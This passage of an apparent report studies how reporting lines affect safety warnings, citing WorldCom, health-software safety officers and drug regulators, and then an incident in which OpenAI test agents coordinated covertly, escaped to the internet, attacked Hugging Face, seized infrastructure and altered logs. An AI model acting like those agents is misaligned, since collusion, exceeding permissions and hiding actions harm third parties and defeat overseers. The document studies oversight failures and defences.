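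Sullivan also controlled much of what the board saw. An executive's slide for a meeting on May 23, 2002 separated ordinary investment from $2.5 billion labelled "Corporate", much of which was the misrecorded line costs. Sullivan persuaded the executive to remove the split.

Cooper's department had just brought forward an audit of investment spending. On May 29, an employee explained a gap between two sets of figures as "prepaid capacity" and put it at about $800 million a quarter. The auditors had apparently never heard the term. David Myers, the company's controller, suggested in emails to Cooper that there was little worth auditing. Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter because senior managers had things to "clean up" first.

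The auditors carried on. Gene Morse, a manager in the department, gained access to the computer system that held the accounting entries and soon found a false one. The false entries were easy to recognise because they were very large, round sums. On June 17, Cooper and a colleague went to see the people responsible for them. An accountant who had made one entry did not know what it was for, and her superior could not explain it either. Myers finally admitted that no documents supported the entries and said he would not create any.

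By then Cooper had already bypassed Sullivan. Early in the audit, she had raised the matter with Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and Farrell Malone of KPMG. WorldCom later told the SEC, the American securities regulator, that KPMG had become its outside auditor only on May 16. Bobbitt and Malone encouraged her to continue but wanted more information before taking the matter to the full committee.

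Sullivan defended the accounting to the committee on June 20, and some members without accounting training found his explanation reasonable. On June 24, KPMG and Andersen rejected it, and the company soon dismissed Sullivan. WorldCom announced on June 25 that its figures were false, 27 days after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

Beresford and colleagues concluded that internal audit succeeded despite its reporting structure. They found that reporting to Sullivan made it harder for the auditors to challenge him and may have discouraged employees from bringing them concerns. An article published by AuditBoard, which sells audit software, instead treats the case as proof that a brave audit department with a functional line to the audit committee can hold powerful fraudsters to account.

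Several employees had such concerns. At the end of May, a group from the accounting and reporting departments met Myers, and they all seemed uneasy about the entries, but none of them told internal audit or the committee. Staff who knew that Sullivan had ordered the entries thought they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. The fraud had been going on for three years, and an audit of investment spending in 2001 had not exposed it.

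The timing also helped Cooper. The SEC had sent WorldCom an inquiry in March, its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned in April, and KPMG had no earlier approval of the accounts to defend. The same audit a year earlier might have gone differently. Cases like this also make internal audit look better than it is, because the public rarely hears about auditors who agree to delay an audit.

### What carries over to AI monitoring

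WorldCom's auditors made little progress while they relied on explanations from the people they were auditing, and much more once Morse could look at the entries. This supports giving AI monitors direct access to logs and change records, whoever employs them. Monitors also need someone to receive their warnings, as Bobbitt did. A company can choose that person in advance and schedule regular meetings without managers present.

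Gujarat's repeated measurements may be easier to carry out for AI than for factories. A chimney's smoke has gone by the time a second inspector arrives, but a company can store a conversation and show a second reviewer exactly what the first one saw. Accuracy is harder to judge for conversations, though, because reviewers disagree about borderline cases, whereas a pollution limit is a number. Paying monitors for accuracy would therefore be risky until the company had settled many of these cases and written down the reasons.

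The evidence is weaker on speed. Auditors usually judge past accounts against written rules, and none of these studies measured how long a warning took to reach someone who could act. A separate reporting line for AI monitors might bring out more warnings and still do harm if each arrived five days later. The bank studies resemble daily monitoring even less, since they compare whole companies over years without tracking individual warnings.

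An AI company could test its reporting lines much as Duflo and colleagues tested auditors. It could mix serious conversations it had already handled, unmarked, into the daily alerts. Half of the reviewers would report to the head of the product and half to a separate manager. The company would count how many of the old cases each group passed on, and how quickly. If the true rates were 40% and 60%, about 95 cases in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that the cases were spread over many reviewers. A product with 10 serious conversations a day would produce those 190 cases in 19 days.

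The company would have to assign reviewers to the two managers at random. If it let them choose, the most outspoken might all pick the separate department, and the comparison would have the same flaw as the bank studies. The company would also need to give both groups the same logs and the same access to engineers, so that only the reporting line differed. Even then, the test would cover only the reviewers' part of the process. A manager who received an old case would soon discover nothing was left to fix, so the company could not learn whether that manager would withdraw a popular model.

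## Does a safety role without the final say work? Evidence from health care and drug regulation

Safety staff in health care often have a more urgent job than auditors, who mostly report on what a company has already done. The safety staff judge whether a product should enter or stay in use, and someone else decides. England requires a clinician to sign off the safety of health software. Drug regulators employ specialists who monitor medicines already on sale, and many clinical trials have an outside committee that sees dangerous results before the company does.

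### England's clinical safety officers

Two English standards govern the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use it. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*

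The officer works out how a system could harm patients and records each possibility in a hazard log. If a hospital bought an AI scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, one entry might be that the scribe writes "continue warfarin" when the doctor said to stop it. The officer would list likely causes, such as background noise, and rate the risk by the harm's severity and likelihood. They would then set out controls, such as making the doctor confirm every change of medicine, and rate the risk again with those in place. The log stays open after launch, so a near miss should lead someone to revise it.

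The log feeds into a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces the method to the nuclear industry and contrasts it with compliance checks, under which a product counts as safe if it meets technical standards. A software maker can use one safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own, because a scribe that works well in a quiet clinic may fail in an emergency department. The two kinds of safety case draw on different knowledge, since the maker's officer knows the design and the hospital's officer knows the ward.

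The standards specify the officer's expertise in much more detail than any of the three kinds of independence that IEEE distinguishes. They let the organisation choose the reporting line, so an officer may report to a director who wants the software in use quickly. The officer signs off the safety case, but top management remains accountable for what the organisation deploys. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues compare the job with that of a data protection officer, since both must challenge senior people at awkward moments, such as during a purchase. British law forbids an organisation to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job properly, but the clinical safety standards don't give the safety officer the same protection.

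### Most tools never reach the officer

Early in 2025, Oskrochi's team sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital tools they had in use and how many had safety cases. Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave a total, reporting 14,747 deployments between them. A product that ten hospitals use counts as ten deployments, because each hospital needs its own assessment.

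| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| From both the maker and the organisation using it | 17.3% |
| From the maker only | 8.7% |
| From the organisation only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question. The study's best-known figure, more than 10,000 tools without any documented assurance, is an estimate. Organisations with complete answers reported 5,982 such tools out of 8,536, and Oskrochi and colleagues assumed a similar rate elsewhere. Hospitals also disagreed about which tools the standards cover, with one trust reporting 3 and another 1,115.

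A missing document does not make a tool dangerous, and some existing safety cases are barely altered templates. At least two of the study's four authors sell clinical safety services, so they would benefit if hospitals bought more. But the hospitals supplied the numbers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own failings.

The main lesson for AI companies is that sign-off gives an officer no power over a tool that nobody submits for approval. Some hospitals said they did not ask suppliers for a safety case when buying software. Others looked at older systems only after a serious incident or when an upgrade was due. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, so it is possible, but the largest of them had only 50 tools.

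Officers also have very little time. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) summarises a follow-up study that found about one full-time officer per organisation, or 1.3 in a hospital trust. Trusts reported an average of 107 tools. If a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year, that leaves about 19 hours a year for each tool (1.3 × 1,600 ÷ 107), and probably less, because most officers also have another job. In 11 organisations, the officer was a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who can raise safety concerns near the top but has hardly any time to read a hazard log. Training typically takes 9 to 12 hours.

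Patient Safety Learning's *Digital clinical safety in the UK, an open and informed position* (2025) describes a 2024 survey in which clinical safety officers complained of too little capacity. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in England's health services, found no national oversight or enforcement of the standards, so nobody outside the hospital makes up for this shortage.

### A review without a result so far

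Researchers do not seem to have tested whether hospitals with a clinical safety officer harm fewer patients. Oskrochi's team counted documents rather than injuries. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* credits the standards with helping to identify and reduce risks, but does not compare hospitals that followed them with hospitals that did not. HSSIB's *Ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems* found that record systems still contribute to missed and delayed care. That finding does not show whether safety officers reduce harm, because nobody knows how much there would have been without them.

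Measuring how long faults last would be a better test than counting incidents, because a good officer encourages staff to report problems, which makes a hospital look worse. A fault in one version of QRISK2, a calculator of heart-disease risk, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. If hospitals appointed full-time officers at different times, in a random order, researchers could see whether such faults were found sooner.

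The standards may soon change. In a public consultation for its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, dated June 29 to September 11, 2026, NHS England asked whether to keep the officer, whether to define the role further, and whether people who are not registered clinicians could do it. It planned to analyse the answers and publish a proposed approach. Focus groups held in 2025 all wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, with clearer consequences for ignoring it.

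Those consequences are weak partly because of the law. NHS England explains that health bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, meaning they must take them seriously but can depart from them, even though people often call the standards mandatory. Parliament has since changed the duty to "must comply" and extended it to software suppliers, but the stronger wording will probably take effect only through revised standards.

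### Vioxx and the office that approved it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest parallel to a team that judges its own release. In 2004 its Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do if one later proved dangerous. A separate Office of Drug Safety studied medicines already on sale, but could only advise. An AI company would have the same arrangement if the head of a launch decided whether to recall the model after hearing from monitors in another department. The parallel is imperfect because the FDA neither made the drugs nor profited from them. Its reviewers had only their earlier judgement to defend, so the case is a useful test of how much the wish to defend a past decision can matter on its own.

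The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from the drug company Merck, in May 1999. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The label did not include the heart findings until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after another trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with Vioxx as with a placebo.

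Meanwhile David Graham, a scientist in the Office of Drug Safety, had studied the records of 1.4 million patients and found a higher risk of heart attack among those taking Vioxx, especially at high doses. In November 2004 he told the Senate Finance Committee that the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He estimated this by applying the risk seen in trials to everyone who had taken it. He also testified that senior colleagues had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that an office that had approved a drug had a conflict of interest in judging it afterwards.

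A different reporting line would not have removed all the delay. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate with Merck. The FDA's outside advisers discussed the heart findings in February 2001, and the new label came 14 months later.

The FDA's review of antidepressants is a clearer example of managers overruling an adviser. Andrew Mosholder, a safety reviewer at the agency, analysed trials in children and found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among those taking the drugs. Managers thought the events had been classified unreliably, and did not let him present his conclusion at a public meeting in February 2004. They commissioned outside experts to reclassify the cases, and the new analysis gave a similar answer. The FDA ordered its most prominent type of warning that October. Waiting for better data was defensible, but it took eight months,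 and the public meeting went ahead without an analysis that turned out to be broadly right.

### Why the FDA wanted one office to decide

FDA officials defended joint responsibility for approval and later safety by arguing that nobody can judge a drug's risks without knowing its benefits. A drug that causes some heart attacks may still be worth having if it prevents more deaths from stomach bleeding. The reviewers who approved it have read its trials and know which patients have no alternative. A safety office that answers only for harm might withdraw too many drugs, since nobody blames it for patients who go untreated. The antidepressant warning partly supports this argument. Several studies found that doctors treated fewer depressed young people after the warning, and some linked this to more suicide attempts, though other researchers dispute that link.

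The same argument applies to a chatbot. A separate monitor that sees the patients the chatbot misled, but not those it persuaded to see a doctor, might want to stop it from discussing medicines at all. The argument is weaker as a reason for giving the final decision to whoever approved the product, because someone who didn't approve it can also weigh its benefits against its risks.

Two official inquiries in 2006 criticised the FDA's process, but neither recommended separating the two offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March that the FDA had no clear criteria for deciding what to do about a drug on sale, or when to do it. The safety office did not systematically track its own recommendations, and its staff often never learned what happened to them. GAO recommended tracking safety problems and creating a better way to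 settle disputes, because the existing procedure left too much to the head of the centre that contained both offices.

In September the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended putting someone from the safety office on the team reviewing each new drug. It also recommended that the safety office and the approving office share authority over safety decisions after approval. Safety specialists would then know a drug before it went on sale, and the approving office could no longer make those later decisions alone. But if the two offices disagreed, they might do nothing until someone above them intervened.

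Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed an independent centre for medicines already on sale, but Congress instead strengthened the FDA as a whole. A law of September 2007 let the agency order label changes and further studies, require special safety programmes for risky drugs, and build a system for searching large collections of patient records. In 2009 the FDA's two offices signed an agreement that aimed to give safety staff an equal voice on serious problems.

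### A separate safety committee in Europe

The European Union has separated the work further. In July 2012 its medicines agency set up the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) to investigate harm from medicines in use. A different committee recommends which medicines to approve. PRAC's members come mostly from national regulators, with some independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals.

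PRAC can recommend a new warning, a restriction or a suspension, but it does not make the final decision. For medicines with EU-wide approval, the approval committee gives the final scientific opinion and the European Commission makes the legal decision. For most others, a group of national regulators considers the recommendation. The committee or the regulators' group can disagree with PRAC but must explain its scientific reasons in writing. A similar rule would discourage a manager from leaving a warning unanswered for a month, because doing nothing would require a signed explanation.

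The rule does not guarantee quick action. Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that hospitals infuse after heavy blood loss. Regulators restricted it in 2013 because it can damage the kidneys and raise the risk of death in critically ill patients. In January 2018 PRAC recommended suspending it because doctors were still giving it to patients who should not have had it. The Commission asked whether some patients had no good alternative. PRAC repeated its recommendation, but the national regulators kept the fluid on sale under tighter controls. A later study showed that doctors were still ignoring the restrictions. PRAC recommended suspension again in February 2022, and the Commission ordered it in May, more than four years after the first recommendation.

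No study seems to have isolated the effect of separation on how quickly regulators acted in either place. Europe introduced new reporting duties and legal powers along with PRAC, and the United States changed the FDA's powers, data and internal procedures within a few years, so comparing delays before and after would mix the effects of all these changes. In a 2017 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Downing and colleagues found that 71 of the 222 new treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a safety announcement. The median time to the first of these was 4.2 years. Part of that wait is unavoidable, because rare side effects take time to appear.

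### Committees that see the results first

Independent data monitoring committees have no more formal power than PRAC, yet companies often act on their advice within days. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. The committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians with no other part in the trial, reviews the unblinded results during the trial. It can recommend that the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, stop or change the trial. The FDA's draft guidance of February 2024 covers both independence and the confidentiality of the data, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

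An outside committee's recommendation can lead to quick action, as it did with Vioxx. The committee for the drug's placebo trial recommended stopping the trial in September 2004. Merck told the FDA on September 27 and withdrew the drug three days later, after four years of argument over weaker evidence. Because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, Merck could not easily explain the heart problems another way. Access to the data alone had not been enough earlier, when the committee for the 2000 trial also saw more heart problems among Vioxx patients but let the trial continue.

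Such committees usually agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before they act, because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks once, using the common 5% threshold, it has a 5% chance of mistaking luck for an effect. The chance of making that mistake at least once rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 25% with 20. A common remedy is to act on an early check only if luck alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times.

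An AI company could copy this by keeping half of its users on the old model for a while and letting only separate monitors see the comparison. In the running example of 10 serious conversations a day, the old model would produce 5 a day among half the users. If the update doubled the rate, the other half would have 10 a day. The difference would typically pass the 5% threshold after about three days and the stricter one after about a week, when the counts would be near 35 and 70. The stricter threshold adds about four days but prevents most of the false alarms that daily checking would cause. A company should not wait a week if a single conversation is bad enough to justify a recall, just as trial committees can recommend stopping without a statistical result.

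### Who watches AI inside hospitals

Hospitals now have to decide who should monitor AI that they mostly did not build. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, such as ones that estimate a patient's risk of falling or returning to hospital. Most of these hospitals got models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias. Federal figures for 2024 show that 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and roughly four in five of those said they monitored models after introducing them. Hospitals tended to name several groups as responsible, often a committee along with heads of departments. The hospitals were reporting on their own work, and the surveys covered prediction models much better than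 chatbots or AI scribes.

Hospitals that monitor a model themselves can find problems its maker missed. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was made by Epic, which supplies software for patient records. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team could test the model without seeing inside it because they had the patients' records and could check who had developed sepsis.

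Smaller hospitals may have no such team. In England, focus groups told NHS England that the safety standards lacked rules on governing AI and needed stronger monitoring after a system goes into use. Clinicians can also blame the wrong thing when a model fails. If an AI scribe leaves out a dose change, the hospital may record it as a doctor's mistake, in which case the maker will never hear about it. An officer can raise such a case with a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, but only after recognising that the software was at fault. NHS England promises in *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* to keep supporting the network of guardians.

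### Expertise, access and the right to decide

The health roles differ mainly in what their holders know, what they can see and what happens when they object.

| Role | Expertise | Access | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety officer | Clinical practice, with brief safety training | The local system, if somebody submits it | Signs off the safety case; management decides |
| FDA safety office in 2004 | Side effects across large populations | Reports and patient records | Advised the approving office |
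| PRAC | Drug safety, from across the EU | Company data and national reports | Recommends; others must justify disagreement |
| Data monitoring committee | Medicine and statistics | Unblinded results that the sponsor has not seen | Recommends stopping; the sponsor decides |
| Hospital AI committee | Local patients and working practices | Patients' outcomes, but rarely the model itself | Can usually stop local use |

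Expertise mattered most where a warning was hard to interpret, as with antidepressants and the first Vioxx trial. At AI companies, the team that ships a model has the most expertise, so the Institute of Medicine's proposal to put a safety specialist on each review team before approval suits them well. The specialist would learn why the builders made their choices and could keep working on the model after release, under a different manager.

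Good access to the data made the formal right to decide less important. Merck could have ignored its trial committee, but it would have had to explain why it kept selling a drug after independent experts had seen the harm in a direct comparison. Clinical safety officers seem to have a stronger right because they can refuse to sign, but hospitals put most tools into use without asking them. A company that wants its monitors' approval to matter therefore has to set up its release software to block updates that lack it.

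The power to stop a product matters most when the evidence is good and the decision-maker still disagrees, as with hydroxyethyl starch. A company that does not want to give monitors that power could borrow PRAC's rule and require anyone who rejects their advice to explain why in writing. If no explanation arrived by the deadline, the restriction the monitors recommended would take effect automatically. The deadline would have to be much shorter than in drug regulation, where PRAC has 60 days to make a recommendation in an urgent review.

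## How OpenAI handled early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during OpenAI's internal tests, so it was not strictly a failure of post-deployment monitoring. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and ran them as agents, which are copies that each use a computer to work on a task independently. Hundreds of these agents found unapproved ways to message each other and reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to help themselves pass the test.

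The case is still relevant to reporting lines because acting on these warnings required the same four steps as acting on a warning about a released model. Staff had to notice the behaviour, understand it and tell someone with authority, who then had to stop the tests. Stopping the tests should have been easier than recalling a product.

OpenAI left some of its product safeguards out of the tests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. The case is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI handled warnings than of how much danger ChatGPT's users were in.

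### Who knew what, and when

Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper saw these messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, according to the text of the article that Business Standard reprinted.

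OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. Pusateri added that OpenAI knew it had to improve its security work faster and had slowed some of its AI development. The response, as summarised in Chinese in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), defends the company's general practice but does not explain why the executives answered the two employees as they did.

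In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed whom it told. One team knew, but the information did not reach everyone who would need it, so The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is imprecise in stating that OpenAI "knew" at this point.

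On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. They let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff determined that the test did not need to stop. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that they "advised" that stopping was not required. If staff only advised, someone else may have made the decision, and the report does not identify that person.

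Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed a shared software service. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were cooperating. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

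The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune, 2026). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the tests that day, connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and announced OpenAI's involvement on July 21.

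The agents first reached the internet through the shared service on May 26, about 54 days before the July 19 alert. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which left enough time to prevent it.

### Where each warning failed

| When | Who had the warning | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Top executives | They put the release schedule first | Action |
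| Late May | An internal team | The leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of what it had seen | Escalation, and perhaps understanding |
| June 27 | On-call responders | They advised that the test could continue | Understanding, and therefore action |
| July 5 | Leaders of incident response | They repaired the damage without knowing the background | Understanding, because earlier warnings had not reached them |
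| July 8 to 19 | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | The agents attacked Hugging Face and then OpenAI's own network | Noticing |

In the last row, monitoring was missing. OpenAI had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran this software on many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

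That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. After the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so it was partly evaluating the monitor on behaviour it had been improved to detect. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the test had continued after the security team received an alert on June 27.

Better monitoring software would not have helped in late May, because people had already seen the behaviour. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the team told its manager, who let the matter drop, or thought the behaviour was a curiosity and told nobody. The first would be a failure of escalation, while the second would mean the team had not understood what it saw.

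The June 27 warning seems to have got lost within incident response itself. On-call staff knew that day that agents were using a message board, but eight days later the leaders of incident response still did not. If staff had noted the warning in a shared record, and someone had checked that record before the tests restarted, that might have been enough to connect the two incidents.

Models in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so an alert that one is doing so can seem like evidence that the test is working. For that reason, it would be unfair to say that the on-call responders refused to act. Reviewers of chatbot conversations also face false alarms, but the problem is worse in a hacking test. The responders had to judge whether the agents were still within the limits of the test. The message board was a strong sign that they were not, because OpenAI had meant these agents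 to work separately. OpenAI has not explained why the responders thought the test could continue.

The executives' reply to the emails is closer to a refusal. According to the newspaper, they gave the release date as the reason for going ahead, and did not say that the monitoring was adequate or ask for more evidence. But the emails do not prove that the executives rejected the specific monitors that could have caught the agents. The employees complained about monitoring during tests in general, and the published accounts do not mention a request to run the reasoning monitors on ExploitGym.

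OpenAI admitted a mistake over the early signals in only one of its two August 26 documents. The technical report says that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter public account says that they "should have".

### What a different reporting line could have changed

OpenAI's July reorganisation, which placed its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, came too late to explain most of these failures. Zeff (2026) reported it on July 10 in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, after the agents had regained internet access. The emails, the late May observations and the responses of June 27 and July 5 also came before the report. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days of it, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the reorganisation delayed detection of the attack.

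An earlier change may be more relevant. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* cites a report by The Information that in March safety began reporting to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president. If that arrangement still held in May and June, the people who studied models' behaviour and the people who answered security alerts reported up to different executives.

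Understanding what these agents were doing took both security and safety expertise. A security engineer could see that somebody had misused a credential, while a safety researcher was more likely to recognise that agents had started cooperating against instructions. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. The split between the two teams may explain why the warnings were lost, but this is a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which team saw the agents in May. A manager in charge of both teams might also have been too senior to hear about one odd agent.

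Different reporting lines would probably have helped with some failures more than others:

- The emails had already reached top executives, so moving the two employees to another department would not have given them a more powerful audience. A line to the board, or to an outsider who could publish, might have done.
- An independent monitoring team with the right to choose what it examined could have insisted on running the reasoning monitors on these tests. Without that right, it might have had the same gap.
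- On June 27, a responder who answered to someone outside the testing programme might have been readier to stop the test, but there is no sign that on-call staff feared a manager. Clear rules about what agents could do during a test would have addressed the likelier problem, which was that the responders misjudged what they saw.
- On July 5, the leaders mainly needed the earlier observations. They could have received these from a colleague in any department.

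Reporting to the board does not guarantee that a warning is acted on either. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The five also said that some staff came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The board had heard that employees thought security was too weak, but not necessarily a warning that could have prevented this intrusion, because those employees worried about outsiders obtaining OpenAI's technology, not about agents escaping a test.

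The late-May observation may be the best argument for an independent team, depending on what happened to it. If a manager who wanted the training to continue heard about the agent and kept quiet, a reporting channel that bypassed the manager could have carried the warning further. But no one would have used that channel if the team never thought the observation was worth reporting.

### New rules for stopping and restarting

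OpenAI's reforms mostly address lost information and uncertainty about who decides. In its August report, OpenAI said it was centralising its incident response and expanding its existing plan for AI safety incidents to include a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developers' intentions.

The procedure will set severity levels and the response each requires. Its examples of behaviour that may need escalation include agents trying to get around their limits and agents cooperating across separate tests without permission. If the procedure had been in force in late May, staff could have compared what they saw with a rule instead of deciding for themselves whether it was interesting or alarming.

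OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart matters as much as the authority to stop. OpenAI's responders interrupted the agents on July 5, but the hacking tests resumed two days later, before the company understood what had happened. Requiring both safety and security staff to approve a restart would have given someone a reason to ask what the agents had been doing.

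In its account, OpenAI does not say who will hold these rights. If the executive responsible for the tests has the final say on restarting them, the new procedure will be clearer than the old one but no more independent. The company did put its response to the incident through two existing bodies, the Safety Advisory Group (internal safety leaders who make recommendations to management) and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

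OpenAI had made two changes by August 26. It now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra-class models, its next and more capable generation, it requires them whenever the model can use tools. Automated alerts also now page both researchers and security engineers when a monitor detects that a model has done something misaligned or dangerous, so neither group has to pass the warning on to the other.

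For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Before this rule, someone who wanted to stop a test apparently had to make the case for stopping it.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, and took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The first of these actions in OpenAI's timeline came at 14:43, more than two hours after a 30-minute limit would have expired. Such a limit might have prevented them if the alert had counted as severe and responders could have worked out in time which activity to pause. The second assumption may be too optimistic, because OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later.

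The rule might not have changed the decision on June 27. The responders had a genuine alert and knew its source, so in one sense they had established that it was not a false positive and would have had to stop the test. But they might also have called it false because the test was expected to produce hacking. To prevent that, OpenAI would need to define a false positive as an alert where the agents stayed within their permissions, rather than one responders could explain.

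Pausing when in doubt makes sense, as some invented figures show. Suppose that an unnecessary pause delays testing by one day and that ignoring a real warning delays it by 40 days, because the company then has to shut everything down and investigate. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is real exceeds 2.5% (1 ÷ 40). The 40-day figure is plausible, since OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, 38 days after the July 19 alert. But if the monitors produced a severe false alarm every day, pausing for a day each time would end testing altogether, and staff would start declaring alerts false within half an hour.

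OpenAI eventually wants systems that shut down activity automatically in severe cases. The shutdown would then not depend on a responder who might be tired or afraid of delaying a launch. But people would still set the severity threshold, and a company under pressure to release a model could raise it.

### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI also let outsiders study the intrusion. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

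OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would therefore leave much of the motive in place.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also altered their own records and successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, although only on a small scale. This complicates the advice to give monitors direct access to logs, because a log that the model can change can mislead an independent team as easily as the team that built the model. At least one copy of the log has to be stored where the model can't change it.

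OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for METR's investigation. After the investigators noted gaps in the records they had received, OpenAI invited them back and provided a fuller set, which METR thinks greatly strengthened the findings. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

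METR did not investigate who at OpenAI had ignored or missed the warnings. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, and METR focused mostly on July 7 onwards. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents in training. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers. Almost all public information about the decisions of May 26 to July 19 therefore comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have confirmed much more about the agents than about the managers.

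METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It admits that this worry affected some of its judgments during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

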